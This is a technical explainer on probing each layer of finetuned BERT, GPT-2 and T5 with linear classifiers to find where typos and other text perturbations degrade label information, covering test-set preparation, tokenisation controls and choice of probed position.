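# Using linear probes to find which layers of a finetuned transformer are affected by text perturbations

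## The question and the basic method

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal states to find out what information can easily be read from them. They train a probe on each layer of a language model, then score the probes on both clean and damaged text to see roughly where in the model a typing error or a missing word starts to do harm. The models here are finetuned transformers. The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, and finetuning means taking a model already trained on a large amount of raw text and training it further on labelled examples of one task.

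In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) tested three finetuned transformers: Google's BERT and T5, and OpenAI's GPT-2. A BERT finetuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative correctly labelled "collateral damage finally delivers the goods for schwarzenegger fans" as positive. With one letter changed, so that "delivers" became "delivxrs", it labelled the sentence negative. The small difference in spelling turned into a wrong answer somewhere in the twelve layers of computation between the text and the label.

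*Perturbation* is the usual word for a defined change to the input text. Error rates alone do not show which layers of a model a perturbation affects. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares six kinds of perturbation in language models, points out that worse output does not explain how the computation inside the model changed, and that a small change in output may hide a large shift in the internal states.

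### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are split into fragments. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and GPT-2 has 50,257. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe GPT-2's scheme as a middle ground between words and characters. A vocabulary of this size is unlikely to contain "delivxrs", so the tokenizer will break it into several fragments, none of which means anything like "delivers". A single wrong letter can therefore remove a whole word from the model's input and lengthen the sequence.

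An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the versions that Neerudu and colleagues studied (BERT-base, the smallest GPT-2 and T5-base). BERT adds a vector for the token's place in the sequence and another for the sentence it belongs to. The result is layer 0. After it come twelve blocks, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. The feed-forward part, also known as a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) credits it with most of the extraction of features. Each part adds its output to the vector already there, so that at any one position

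$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts of block $\ell$. The vector $h_\ell$ is the position's *hidden state* at layer $\ell$. It is a running sum: the embedding plus everything that the blocks up to that point have added. Papers on interpretability often call this sum the residual stream.

The formula fits GPT-2 and T5 better than BERT because of where each model normalises its vectors, that is, rescales them to a standard size. GPT-2 and T5 normalise the input to each part, which leaves the sum unchanged. BERT follows the original transformer design and normalises the sum after every addition.

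Because the hidden state is a sum, one might expect a typo's effect to travel up through the layers unchanged. It does not, for a reason that *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* sets out. Let $d_\ell$ be the difference at one position between the hidden state for the perturbed text and the one for the clean text. Then

$$d_\ell = d_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (\Delta a_j + \Delta m_j)$$

where $\Delta$ marks the change in each contribution. The original difference $d_0$ stays in the sum, but every block responds to altered input with an altered output, and since the blocks are nonlinear, no simple rule gives those alterations in advance. They may amplify the difference or largely cancel it. One has to measure.

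### How BERT, GPT-2 and T5 differ

BERT is an encoder whose attention runs in both directions, so every position can draw on every other from the first block onwards. Each input begins with a special classification token, and the finetuned model computes its label from that token's final hidden state. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) added only one new set of weights for this, a matrix $W$ with a row for each label. They multiplied the hidden state by $W$ and applied softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. Finetuning adjusted $W$ together with all the model's other parameters. BERT's last step is therefore a linear classifier on a single hidden state, which is also the form of a linear probe.

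GPT-2 is a decoder, and its causal attention mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. If a typo first changes the fifth token, the hidden states of the first four tokens stay the same in every layer. Only the last token can draw on the whole sentence, so it is the natural place to look for a label.

T5 has an encoder and a decoder, each with twelve blocks, and about 220 million parameters in total, roughly twice as many as BERT-base. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) treats every task as text generation, so a finetuned T5 classifies by writing out a label such as "entailment". The encoder processes the input with attention in both directions. The decoder produces the output one token at a time, using its own earlier outputs and, through an extra attention sublayer in each block,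 the encoder's final states. A typo in the input therefore enters the encoder directly and affects the decoder only through the encoder's output.

The *read position* is the token position whose hidden state the finetuned model uses to predict the label. It is the classification token in BERT, the last token in GPT-2, and the decoder position that produces the label word in T5.

### The tasks

Much of the work on these models uses GLUE, a collection of nine English sentence-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Five of these tasks come up repeatedly below.

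| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a string of words is a grammatical English sentence | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from online news mean the same thing | 3,700 |
| RTE | Whether one passage implies another | 2,500 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence implies a copy of itself with a noun in place of an ambiguous pronoun | 634 |

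Scores on these tasks are not directly comparable. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are equivalent, so a classifier that always answers yes gets 68% right. CoLA is also unbalanced, and Wang and colleagues score it by the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for uninformed guessing. WNLI's development set reuses sentences from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that has memorised its training data will do worse than chance. For this reason, and because WNLI has so few examples, a layer-by-layer result on it deserves little weight.

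### Probing layer by layer

The method comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer of a trained network to predict the image's category. They compared these probes to thermometers because they take readings at many points without influencing the network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe at the first of sixteen measuring points was wrong on 94% of validation images and the probe at the last was wrong on 31%. The error rate fell at almost every point in between.

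They also used probes to find a fault in a deliberately unwieldy 128-layer network, which had a shortcut around its first half and was trained to recognise handwritten digits. Training appeared to work by the usual measures, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

Neerudu and colleagues applied the idea to perturbed text so they could rank the layers of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 by how strongly each perturbation affected them. The procedure has five steps.

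1. Perturb the test sentences. Make a damaged copy of each one by a fixed rule, for instance by replacing each character with a probability of 10%. The rule should be label-preserving, meaning that the original correct label is still correct afterwards. A review with "delivxrs" in it is still a positive review.
2. Extract the hidden states. Run the finetuned model, with its weights frozen, on the clean training sentences, the clean test sentences and the damaged copies. Save the hidden state at the read position after every layer. For BERT that makes thirteen vectors per sentence, from layer 0 to layer 12.
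3. Train one probe per layer, on clean text only. The probe for layer $\ell$ computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, and training sets $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so as to predict the task's labels. With two labels this is ordinary logistic regression.
4. Score every probe twice, once on the clean test sentences and once on their damaged copies, without refitting it.
5. Compare the layers. The accuracy drop at a layer is the probe's accuracy on the clean sentences minus its accuracy on the damaged ones, and the layers with the largest drops are the candidates for "most affected".

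The method doesn't take much computing. Most of the work is in running the model, which has to happen only once per sentence. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but once they had saved the features to disk, they could read back those for 6,000 images a second. Fitting the probes is also a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a difference between two layers is unlikely to come from luck in training.

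A probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own capacity as well as on the hidden states. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes a standing disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers prefer the simplest probe, so that a good score can be attributed to the hidden states. Others prefer the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates how much information the states contain. For locating the effect of a typo in a finetuned classifier, the case for a simple probe, such as a linear classifier, seems stronger. BERT's output layer is linear, so the model can't use information that only an elaborate probe could extract from the last layer. This argument is weaker for earlier layers, whose output still passes through many nonlinear steps.

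### Three meanings of "take effect"

Asking where a perturbation takes effect can mean asking where the hidden states first differ, where the label becomes harder to read from them, or which layer's computation causes the error. These are separate questions, and a drop in probe accuracy is evidence about the second.

The layer where the hidden states first differ can be worked out without an experiment. At the misspelt word, they differ at layer 0 because the tokens are different. At BERT's classification token, they are identical at layer 0 because that token is the same in every input, but they can differ from layer 1, once attention has brought in information from the rest of the sentence. The size of the difference is more interesting. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports an experiment on 500 inputs to a finetuned twelve-layer BERT,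 using the token replacements that disturbed each sentence least. The average distance between original and perturbed states grew with depth and shrank only at the last layer. The effect also varies with position in the sentence. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes a large rotation of the hidden state at the misspelt token, which fades quickly at the positions after it.

However, a large distance doesn't necessarily make the label harder to read from the hidden state. With two labels, a linear classifier decides by the sign of $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ is the classifier's weight vector. A perturbation that moves $h$ by $d$ changes this score by $w \cdot d$. If $d$ is perpendicular to $w$, the score doesn't change, however long $d$ is. Even a short $d$ can flip the label if it changes the sign of the score. The probes therefore measure readability separately from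 distance.

How easily a probe can read the label from a layer is also different from how much information the layer holds about it. Alain and Bengio point out that processing can never add information about the label that the input lacked, but their probes still did better with depth. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw computer code for it. The code holds more information, but a person would recognise the danger only from the photograph. So when a probe fails on misspelt text, the label may still be in the hidden state in a form that the probe cannot use. In a transformer, a probe also reads only one position, so the label may be recoverable from other positions but not yet have reached that one.

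Probe accuracy may drop well after the layer that causes the error. Suppose BERT's second block normally helps combine word fragments into a usable representation of the whole word, but fails on the fragments of "delivxrs". Suppose also that sentiment becomes readable at the classification token only from layer 8. The probes at layers 1 to 7 are then close to guessing even on clean text, so the typo can barely lower their accuracy. The drop appears at layer 8, six blocks after the fault. A probe can also fail where the model does not. *Latent Undertow* finds that ordinary typos break probes on large language models but leave the models' interpretation of what a user wants largely intact.

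Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, distinguish observational techniques, which show what a model represents, from interventional ones, which alter an internal state and show what the model uses. Probing is observational. Identifying a cause requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from another run and records how the output changes. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) maps, layer by layer, how much perturbations alter the hidden states, which layers patching implicates, and where a small trained add-on can repair the damage. The three maps differ, and the add-on did the most harm when placed in the layers that patching implicated.

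## Preparing the perturbed test set

A probe's accuracy can drop on perturbed text for reasons that have little to do with how the model handles misspelled or missing words. The perturbation may change the correct label, or the number of tokens as well as their content. Both problems arise before the model runs, and with a carefully prepared test set we can rule out the first and measure the second.

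### The eight perturbations

Neerudu and colleagues used eight automatic rules to perturb the text. The rules' definitions closely follow those in *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022), in which Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues perturbed video captions to test models that match text to video.

| Perturbation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop nouns | Delete the nouns | "the dog chased a cat" → "the chased a" |
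| Drop verbs | Delete the verbs | "He may not have been there" → "He may not there" |
| Drop first word | Delete the first word | "A civilian policeman was killed" → "civilian policeman was killed" |
| Drop last word | Delete the last word | "A civilian policeman was killed" → "A civilian policeman was" |
| Swap words | Exchange the places of words | "At what point does oxygen toxicity begin" → "point what At does oxygen toxicity begin" |
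| Add words | Insert irrelevant words, 10% as many as the text already has | "the film tunes into a grief" → "the film tunes into trouble a grief" |
| Change characters | Replace characters with probability 0.10 | "delivers" → "delivxrs" |
| Switch gender | Change gendered words | "Jon saw him ride into the smoke" → "Jon saw her ride into the smoke" |

The examples for dropped nouns and a dropped last word are invented. The other six come from inputs on which a finetuned BERT changed its answer.

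Anyone repeating the study has to settle some details that these definitions leave open, such as what counts as a verb. The published example drops "have been" but keeps "may", as one would expect from software that tags modal verbs separately.

The character setting is also ambiguous. The film review with "delivxrs" has 60 letters, so a 10% chance of changing each letter should change about six. The example changes only one, which would happen about once in 80 attempts. Either the example is unusually mild, or the probability applied to something other than single letters. A replication should state the unit and report how many characters and words changed.

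Schiappa and colleagues replace each dropped word with an unknown-word marker, which keeps the other words in their positions. Deleting the word instead shortens the text and moves every later word forward. They class dropped words as synthetic perturbations, useful for finding which words a model relies on, and reserve the term "natural" for imitations of real writing mistakes. A layer that is affected when all the verbs are dropped may therefore have little to do with the errors that users make.

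### Why the label has to survive

Deleting the verb from a grammatical sentence in CoLA, the grammar task, usually makes the sentence ungrammatical. A model that then answers "unacceptable" is correct, but it is marked wrong if the old label is kept. The very low CoLA robustness scores that Neerudu and colleagues report for dropped verbs are therefore hard to interpret as a weakness. A fairer test in their paper puts "Amanda carried the package to Pamela" into the passive. The sentence remains grammatical, so BERT's switch to "unacceptable" is a real error.

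In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of sentences that three finetuned BERT-family models had classified correctly, using equal numbers from each class. On CoLA, accuracy against the original labels fell from 100% to about 51%, because the models called most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable and half of the original labels were already "unacceptable". For most of the shuffled sentences, "unacceptable" is the correct answer. On five other GLUE tasks, 75% to 90% of the answers stayed the same.

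For a study of layers, label changes also distort the comparison between one layer and another. Suppose the task has two labels, a probe gets a fraction $a$ of the answers right, and the perturbation does it no harm at all but reverses the correct label in a fraction $r$ of the texts. If the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the reversals, its score against the old labels is

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r = a - r(2a-1)$$

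so the accuracy drop is $r(2a-1)$. With $r = 0.3$, a late layer with a 90% accurate probe shows a drop of 24 points, and an early layer at 60% shows a drop of 6. A layer at chance shows none. Bad labels thus create an affected layer where there is none, and they place it wherever the probe reads the label best.

CoLA is the extreme case, but other tasks have the same problem. In SST-2, dropping the last word of "the film's performances are thrilling" removes the only sign that the review is positive. The rule for adding words is supposed to insert irrelevant ones, but in the table's example it added "trouble" to a positive review, so BERT's change to "negative" is not clearly a failure.

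### How often labels and meanings survive

The evidence comes mostly from research on adversarial attacks, programs that search for small changes to a text that make a model give a wrong answer. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four attacks that replace words with supposedly similar ones, using BERT models finetuned to sort news articles by topic and to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 replacements in context on a scale from 1 to 7 for whether they preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 3% for BAE.

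An attack usually replaces several words. Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every replacement was valid, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

where $p(i)$ is the probability that an attack replaces $i$ words and $q$ is the share of replacements that passed. At $q = 0.24$, an attack with two replacements has a 6% chance of being valid, and one with three has a chance of just over 1%. The totals came to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, with the other two in between. This is the basis for the paper's conclusion that 96% to 99% of the adversarial examples did not preserve meaning.

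The figure is extrapolated from single words, on the assumption that replacements in the same text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the attacks look better than they are. More important here, the figure concerns meaning, which can change without changing the label. For example, a review can go from "superb" to "decent" and still be positive.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked 378 people to judge the sentiment of reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-replacing attacks. People gave the correct label to 89% of the originals and 72% of the altered texts. They correctly labeled 55% of the texts altered by BAE, which is close to guessing, and 86% of those altered by TextFooler, which is not significantly below the originals. The TextFooler result is fairly consistent with the attack's original evaluation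 in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), where human labels for original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time.

So the same attack can almost always fail to preserve a text's meaning but rarely change its correct label. Probe scoring depends on the label, so using the 96% to 99% figures would badly overstate the problem. These attacks also keep only the changes that fool a model, whereas random typos aren't selected that way. Typos seem to be relatively safe. In *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), annotators agreed with one another far more often about reviews with deliberate typos than about reviews with replaced words. But these results don't measure how often labels in RTE stay correct when a noun is removed, so each combination of task and perturbation needs its own check.

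### Auditing a sample by hand

The procedure below combines safeguards from these human studies.

1. Draw about 100 damaged texts at random for each task and perturbation, with equal numbers from each class. Draw from all the damaged texts, since a sample of the model's errors would contain too many broken labels.
2. Mix in the same number of undamaged texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues made sure that no participant in the labelling stage saw both versions of a text, because the original gives away the answer.
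3. Train the raters. *Adversarial GLUE* gave each candidate 20 clean examples, revealed the right answer after each one, and kept those who got at least 85% right.
4. Ask several people to label each text with the task's own question, and let them answer "cannot tell". For *Adversarial GLUE*, five people judged every example, and it passed only if at least four agreed and their answer matched the original label.
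5. Compare the pass rate of the damaged texts with that of the undamaged ones. People disagree with the official labels even on clean text, so only the gap between the two rates is due to the perturbation.
6. Decide what to do before looking at any probe scores. If the gap is small, keep the perturbation. If it is large, leave the perturbation out for that task, or have people check every text and keep only those that pass, together with their originals.

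A sample of 100 texts is enough to reveal serious problems but not to measure their rate precisely. If 90 of the 100 pass, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Raters also need checking. Hauser and colleagues planted pairs such as "good" and "bad" among their questions, and in a trial run many workers agreed that swapping these words would preserve a sentence's meaning.

*Adversarial GLUE* kept only about 10% of its generated examples after filtering, though much of the loss came from an automatic stage that rejected examples if they failed to fool other models or changed more than 15% of the words. The benchmark left out CoLA because it had no well-defined attack for that task. It is also sensible to leave CoLA out when using rules that delete or reorder words. Keeping only the sentences whose label stayed the same would leave mostly ungrammatical ones, so a probe that always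 predicted "unacceptable" would score almost perfectly.

### When a typo changes the tokens

Even when a typo doesn't change the label, it often breaks a word into fragments, as with "delivxrs". This change of tokens is called *retokenisation*. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists how different tokenizers treat "doctor" misspelt as "doctro". GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the correct word as a single token but splits the misspelt one into "doct / ro", while multilingual BERT's splits the misspelling into "doc / tro".

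When a typo splits a word into one more token than before, every later token moves one place along. BERT and GPT-2 add a vector for each token's position, so these later tokens have different hidden states at layer 0 even if they are spelt correctly. In GPT-2, the position the probe reads also moves. T5 uses the distances between tokens instead, and the distances across the split grow. A drop in accuracy after a typo could therefore come from the wrong letters, the split or the shift in position.

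Splitting a word into several tokens probably does some harm by itself. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that language models generally do better when no ordinary word in the input is split this way. This is only a correlation, and texts with rare words may be harder anyway. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, avoided this problem by keeping the text identical and changing only the splits. In OLMo-2 7B, this shifted the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

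Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, devised a control for this. Their models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". They prepared three versions of each definition:

- In the clean version, "young" is one token.
- In the typo version, a random extra letter turns it into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you / neg".
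- In the split version, the word is spelt correctly but enters the model as "y / oung".

The typo and split versions have equally many tokens, so the words that follow stand in the same positions in both. What differs is whether the pieces spell the right word. Tsuji and colleagues used the control to search for neurons that respond to misspelling as such, but it works just as well for probes. Let $A$ be a probe's accuracy at one layer. Then

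$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{typo}} = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{split}}) + (A_{\text{split}} - A_{\text{typo}})$$

The first bracket is the drop in score from splitting the word and shifting its neighbours, and the second is the further drop from the wrong letters. If a layer scored 92% on clean text, 88% on split text and 80% on typos, splitting would account for 4 of the 12 points lost.

Building the split version requires passing token IDs directly to the model, because a tokenizer given "young" will return the single token again. The pieces must also exist in the model's vocabulary. The control is imperfect because "you" is a common word with its own meaning and "y" is not, so the two versions differ in more than spelling. Tsuji and colleagues picked one of the possible splits at random. Averaging over several would make the result depend less on the choice of split.

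An easier check is to separate the typos that changed the number of tokens from those that did not. Typos in the second group tend to produce real words, which can change the meaning of the sentence. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, and 6 of the 14 models then got the answer wrong. Both words are single tokens for those models, so token splitting did not cause the errors, but the typo had replaced "week" with a word that means something else.

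### Pairs, severity and random draws

Each perturbed text should keep the identifier and label of its original, so that the probe's accuracies on original and perturbed text at each layer are computed from the same set of examples. Pairing also shows how many predictions changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right, which can't be determined from the difference between the two accuracies alone.

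Pham and colleagues went further and kept only texts that the finetuned model had classified correctly. This suits their question of how much a working classifier depends on word order, but it seems a mistake for comparing layers. The finetuned model's answer comes from its last layer, so this selection pushes the late probes' scores on clean text towards 100%, which leaves them more room to drop when the text is perturbed.

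A rule can also leave a text unchanged. Pham and colleagues reshuffled until the new order differed from the old one. Retrying doesn't help with gender switching, because many sentences contain no gendered word, so Schiappa and colleagues left it out for a set of cooking captions. If a perturbation changes only one text in ten, its effect on overall accuracy will look small even if the model gets every changed text wrong. It helps to report the share of texts changed and to compute the accuracy drop on those texts separately.

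Comparing perturbation types requires a common measure of severity, and setting each type to the same percentage does not provide one. If each letter has a 10% chance of being changed, a word of $n$ letters stays intact with probability $0.9^n$. For five-letter words that is 59%, so about 41% of them are changed, whereas adding words at 10% inserts only one word for every ten. Changing 10% of five-letter words would require a chance of about 2% per letter. If the 2023 study did apply its setting to each letter, changing characters perturbed the text much more than adding words did, and a ranking of the two partly reflects that difference.

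The share of words affected is a reasonable measure for comparing perturbations. Sentences often have more nouns than verbs, so Schiappa and colleagues added a version that drops a single random noun. Testing several levels of severity is better than testing one, because a finding that the same layer is affected at every level is more believable than one that appears at a single level. Pham and colleagues shuffled single words, then blocks of two and blocks of three, and accuracy on RTE rose from 76% to 82% to 85% as more of the original order was kept.

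Random perturbations should be drawn more than once for each text. A random typo might hit "delivers" in one draw and "for" in the next, which would affect a film review very differently. Pham and colleagues averaged over 10 shuffles, and Jain and colleagues made 30 random versions of each question at each splitting rate. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once and list this as a limitation. Repeated draws of one text aren't independent, so results should be averaged within each text first, and the margin of error should be based on the number of texts. All layers and models should receive the same perturbed texts. Random perturbation is also preferable to targeting the words that matter most to one model, as Tsuji and colleagues did with their typos, because a test set built that way would make comparisons with other models unfair.

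In tasks with two texts, such as MRPC and RTE, either one or both can be perturbed. In the published examples, Neerudu and colleagues changed both texts when they dropped verbs or the first word, swapped words, or switched gender. Pham and colleagues changed only the first sentence in MRPC and only the conclusion in RTE, which is a single sentence, while the passage may be a paragraph. Perturbing one text leaves the other intact as context and makes it easier to describe the change the model had to handle.

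Perturbing one text instead of both can change the result, because models for these tasks rely partly on matching words between the two texts. Dropping the same verbs from both sentences of a paraphrase leaves them as alike as before, whereas random typos in one of them destroy matches. Swapping gendered words in only one text can also change the correct label. If "him" becomes "her" in the passage but not in the conclusion, the two may no longer describe the same person, so the gender swap should apply to both texts or to neither.

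Perturbations should leave the material around the chosen text intact, as Jain and colleagues did with control tokens and prompt templates. Here, that material includes BERT's classification and separator tokens and the short prefix that specifies T5's task. A typo in that prefix would test whether T5 still performs the right task, rather than how it handles perturbed input.

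## Choosing the hidden state to probe in BERT, GPT-2 and T5

BERT produces 260 hidden states for a film review of twenty tokens, one for each token at each layer from 0 to 12. A probe takes a single vector per text at each layer, so researchers have to pick one token position or combine several. This choice can shift the layer where damage appears by several layers, because a typo changes the hidden states of the misspelt word first and affects the probed position only in later layers.

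A probe at the read position tests for information the model's own classifier can use, while a probe on the average of all tokens tests for information anywhere in the sentence, even if it never reaches the classifier. Neerudu and colleagues used the read position for their BERT and GPT-2 probes and token averages to measure how much finetuning had changed each model. Saving both representations takes little extra compute or storage.

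### Averages and maximums

Mean pooling takes the average of the hidden states of all $n$ tokens at a layer. A linear probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ then computes

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{\ell,i}\right) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w \cdot h_{\ell,i} + b\right)$$

where $h_{\ell,i}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. The right-hand side shows that this is the same as scoring every token separately and averaging the scores.

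At layer 0, the probe is therefore close to a classifier that counts words. "Thrilling" raises a review's score wherever it appears in the sentence. The probe can do fairly well on sentiment before the first block has run, so its accuracy can also drop at layer 0 when a typo destroys the word.

The formula also shows that if a perturbation changes one token out of twenty, the change has only a twentieth of its full effect on the score. Similarly, if only one token holds the label, averaging it with the other nineteen may make the label hard to detect. "Present anywhere in the sentence" therefore slightly overstates what the average can detect, and a low score for the average doesn't prove that the label is missing.

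T5 adds no position vectors to its embeddings, so swapping two words doesn't change the average of the layer-0 vectors, provided the tokens stay the same. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't drop, but this follows from arithmetic alone and isn't evidence of how T5 handles word order.

Max pooling takes the largest value of each of the 768 numbers across all tokens. It avoids the dilution caused by averaging, since one token with a large value is enough to set the maximum. However, the result combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that the model itself never uses. It also discards any signal that takes the form of a large negative value. If the other hidden states stay the same, an extra token can raise a maximum but never lower it, so a typo that splits a word into more tokens tends to raise the values. Max pooling seems most useful as a check when the average shows no effect.

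At the last layer, both kinds of pooling include states that the model never uses. A finetuned BERT or GPT-2 classifier predicts the label from the layer-12 state at one position and discards the layer-12 states at all the others. Damage at those other positions can still affect the label at layer 11, because the attention in block 12 uses their states, but it can't at layer 12, so the read position is the better choice there.

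In earlier layers the two readings work best together. The accuracies below are invented to show a pattern that one might find in BERT.

| Layer | Average, clean | Average, typos | Read position, clean | Read position, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 53% | 53% |
| 6 | 85% | 76% | 66% | 62% |
| 10 | 90% | 81% | 91% | 81% |

The average already shows a 10-point drop at layer 2, whereas the read position alone would suggest that typos start to matter somewhere after layer 2 and do most of their harm around layer 10. The most likely explanation is that the words' own hidden states were worse from early on, and the read position got worse as it gathered information from them. If the read position had dropped but the average hardly had, we would instead suspect the step that moves information between positions.

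To process several texts at once, software fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens, which get hidden states too. If a text has 10 tokens and the longest text in the batch has 40, an average over all positions takes three quarters of its terms from padding. The average should instead sum the hidden states of only the real tokens and divide by the number of real tokens. For BERT it also makes sense to leave out the classification and separator tokens, so that the average doesn't already contain the read position.

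### BERT: the classification token

At layer 0, the hidden state of BERT's classification token is the same for every text, so a probe there can only predict the most common label in its training set. On MRPC this still gives about 68% accuracy, which a reader might mistake for evidence that the hidden state contains information about the label.

A perturbation can't change this vector either, so the accuracy drop at layer 0 is exactly zero for typos, missing words and any other perturbation. This doesn't show that BERT's embeddings are robust, so layer 0 should be left out of any ranking based on the classification token. The average can be used instead to study the embeddings.

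The constant vector is still useful for testing the code. If the layer-0 probe gives different predictions for different texts, the code is reading the wrong position or the model is still in training mode. In training mode, dropout randomly sets some values to zero, so even a constant input varies.

The other end of BERT needs a correction to the simple picture in which one matrix turns the final hidden state into label scores. Most researchers run these models with the open-source Transformers library from the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes an extra step for BERT, a dense layer followed by the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The library's BERT classifier computes its scores as

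$$W \tanh(W_p h_{12} + b_p) + b$$

where $h_{12}$ is the classification token's final hidden state and $W_p$ is a matrix of 768 by 768 weights. Pretraining sets these weights through a task in which BERT decides whether one sentence follows another, and finetuning then adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

A linear probe at layer 12 is therefore only approximately the same kind of classifier as the model's own. In the tanh step, changing an input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.76, while changing it from 2 to 3 raises the output by only 0.03. So a perturbation might harm the layer-12 probe but not the model, or the other way round.

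One can fix this by also probing the output of the tanh step, which comes after layer 12. A linear probe there has the same form as the model's final layer. The library's sequence classifier doesn't return this vector, so one has to take it from the underlying BERT model or apply the dense layer and tanh to the saved hidden state. If the drop is small at layer 12 but large after the tanh step, the harm arises in the classifier, not in the twelve blocks.

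### GPT-2: the last real token

Averaging hidden states across tokens gives a result that is harder to interpret in GPT-2 than in BERT, because each GPT-2 hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. In a text of twenty tokens, a typo in token 18 can change only three hidden states per layer, while a typo in token 2 can change nineteen. The average will therefore usually show less harm from the later typo, even if both hurt the model's predictions equally.

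#### Padding

The last token of the text isn't always the last entry in its row of the batch, because padding may follow it. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the library's classifier uses the last non-padding token in each row, but only if the model's configuration defines a padding token. Otherwise it takes the last value in the row. GPT-2 has no padding token by default, so users have to set one in both the tokenizer's and the model's configuration.

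People who write their own extraction code can easily make the mistake of always taking the last entry, even when it is padding. The probe may still score well, since a padding position after the text can attend to all of it. But the extracted vector now depends on the other texts in the batch, because the longest text determines how much padding the others get and so the position number of their last entry. A typo that lengthens the longest text can therefore change the vectors for all the others.

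Padding on the left puts the last real token at the end of every row, but it can shift the position numbers of the real tokens. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, position numbers start at the beginning of the row and include the padding, unless the user supplies other numbers. A text of six tokens behind four padding tokens gets positions 4 to 9 instead of 0 to 5. Hugging Face recommends padding GPT-2 on the right for this reason.

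Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* (2026) corrected a related error in the library's own code for BioGPT, a GPT-style model for biomedical text. The old code chose which entry to read by counting the non-padding tokens and subtracting one, with entries numbered from 0. For the six-token text this gives entry 5, which is the last token if the padding is on the right. With four padding tokens on the left, entry 5 is the second token of the text, so the classifier based its answer on the first two tokens and gave no error message.

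A quick check is to run some texts one at a time, without padding, and compare their hidden states with those from the batch. The two sets should agree except for rounding.

#### Length and position

Even without padding, a typo that splits a word into more tokens shifts the position numbers of the tokens after it. If the last token is spelt correctly, only its position changes at layer 0, so any effect of the typo on the layer-0 probe comes from the change in length. A drop there would suggest that the probe has learned to use text length, perhaps because longer reviews in the training set were more often negative. From layer 1 onwards, both the misspelling and the extra length affect the last token, so separating their effects requires a control such as the correctly spelt but artificially split words described earlier.

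Truncating long texts can also change which token the probe reads. GPT-2 can take 1,024 tokens, far more than most GLUE texts need, but researchers often set a lower limit to save memory. Typos can split words into more tokens, so a text that just fits may exceed the limit once perturbed. The software then removes the end, and the probe reads a token from the middle of the sentence. The limit should leave room for the longest perturbed text.

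#### Dropping the first or last word

Dropping the last word of a sentence changes which word's hidden state the probe reads in GPT-2. When "A civilian policeman was killed" becomes "A civilian policeman was", the probe reads the hidden state at "was" instead of "killed". Because GPT-2 was pretrained to predict the next word at every position, this state probably carries a lot of information about what might follow "was". The probe was trained on complete sentences, which rarely end this way. Its accuracy may drop because the sentence lost information, because the final word is unusual, or both.

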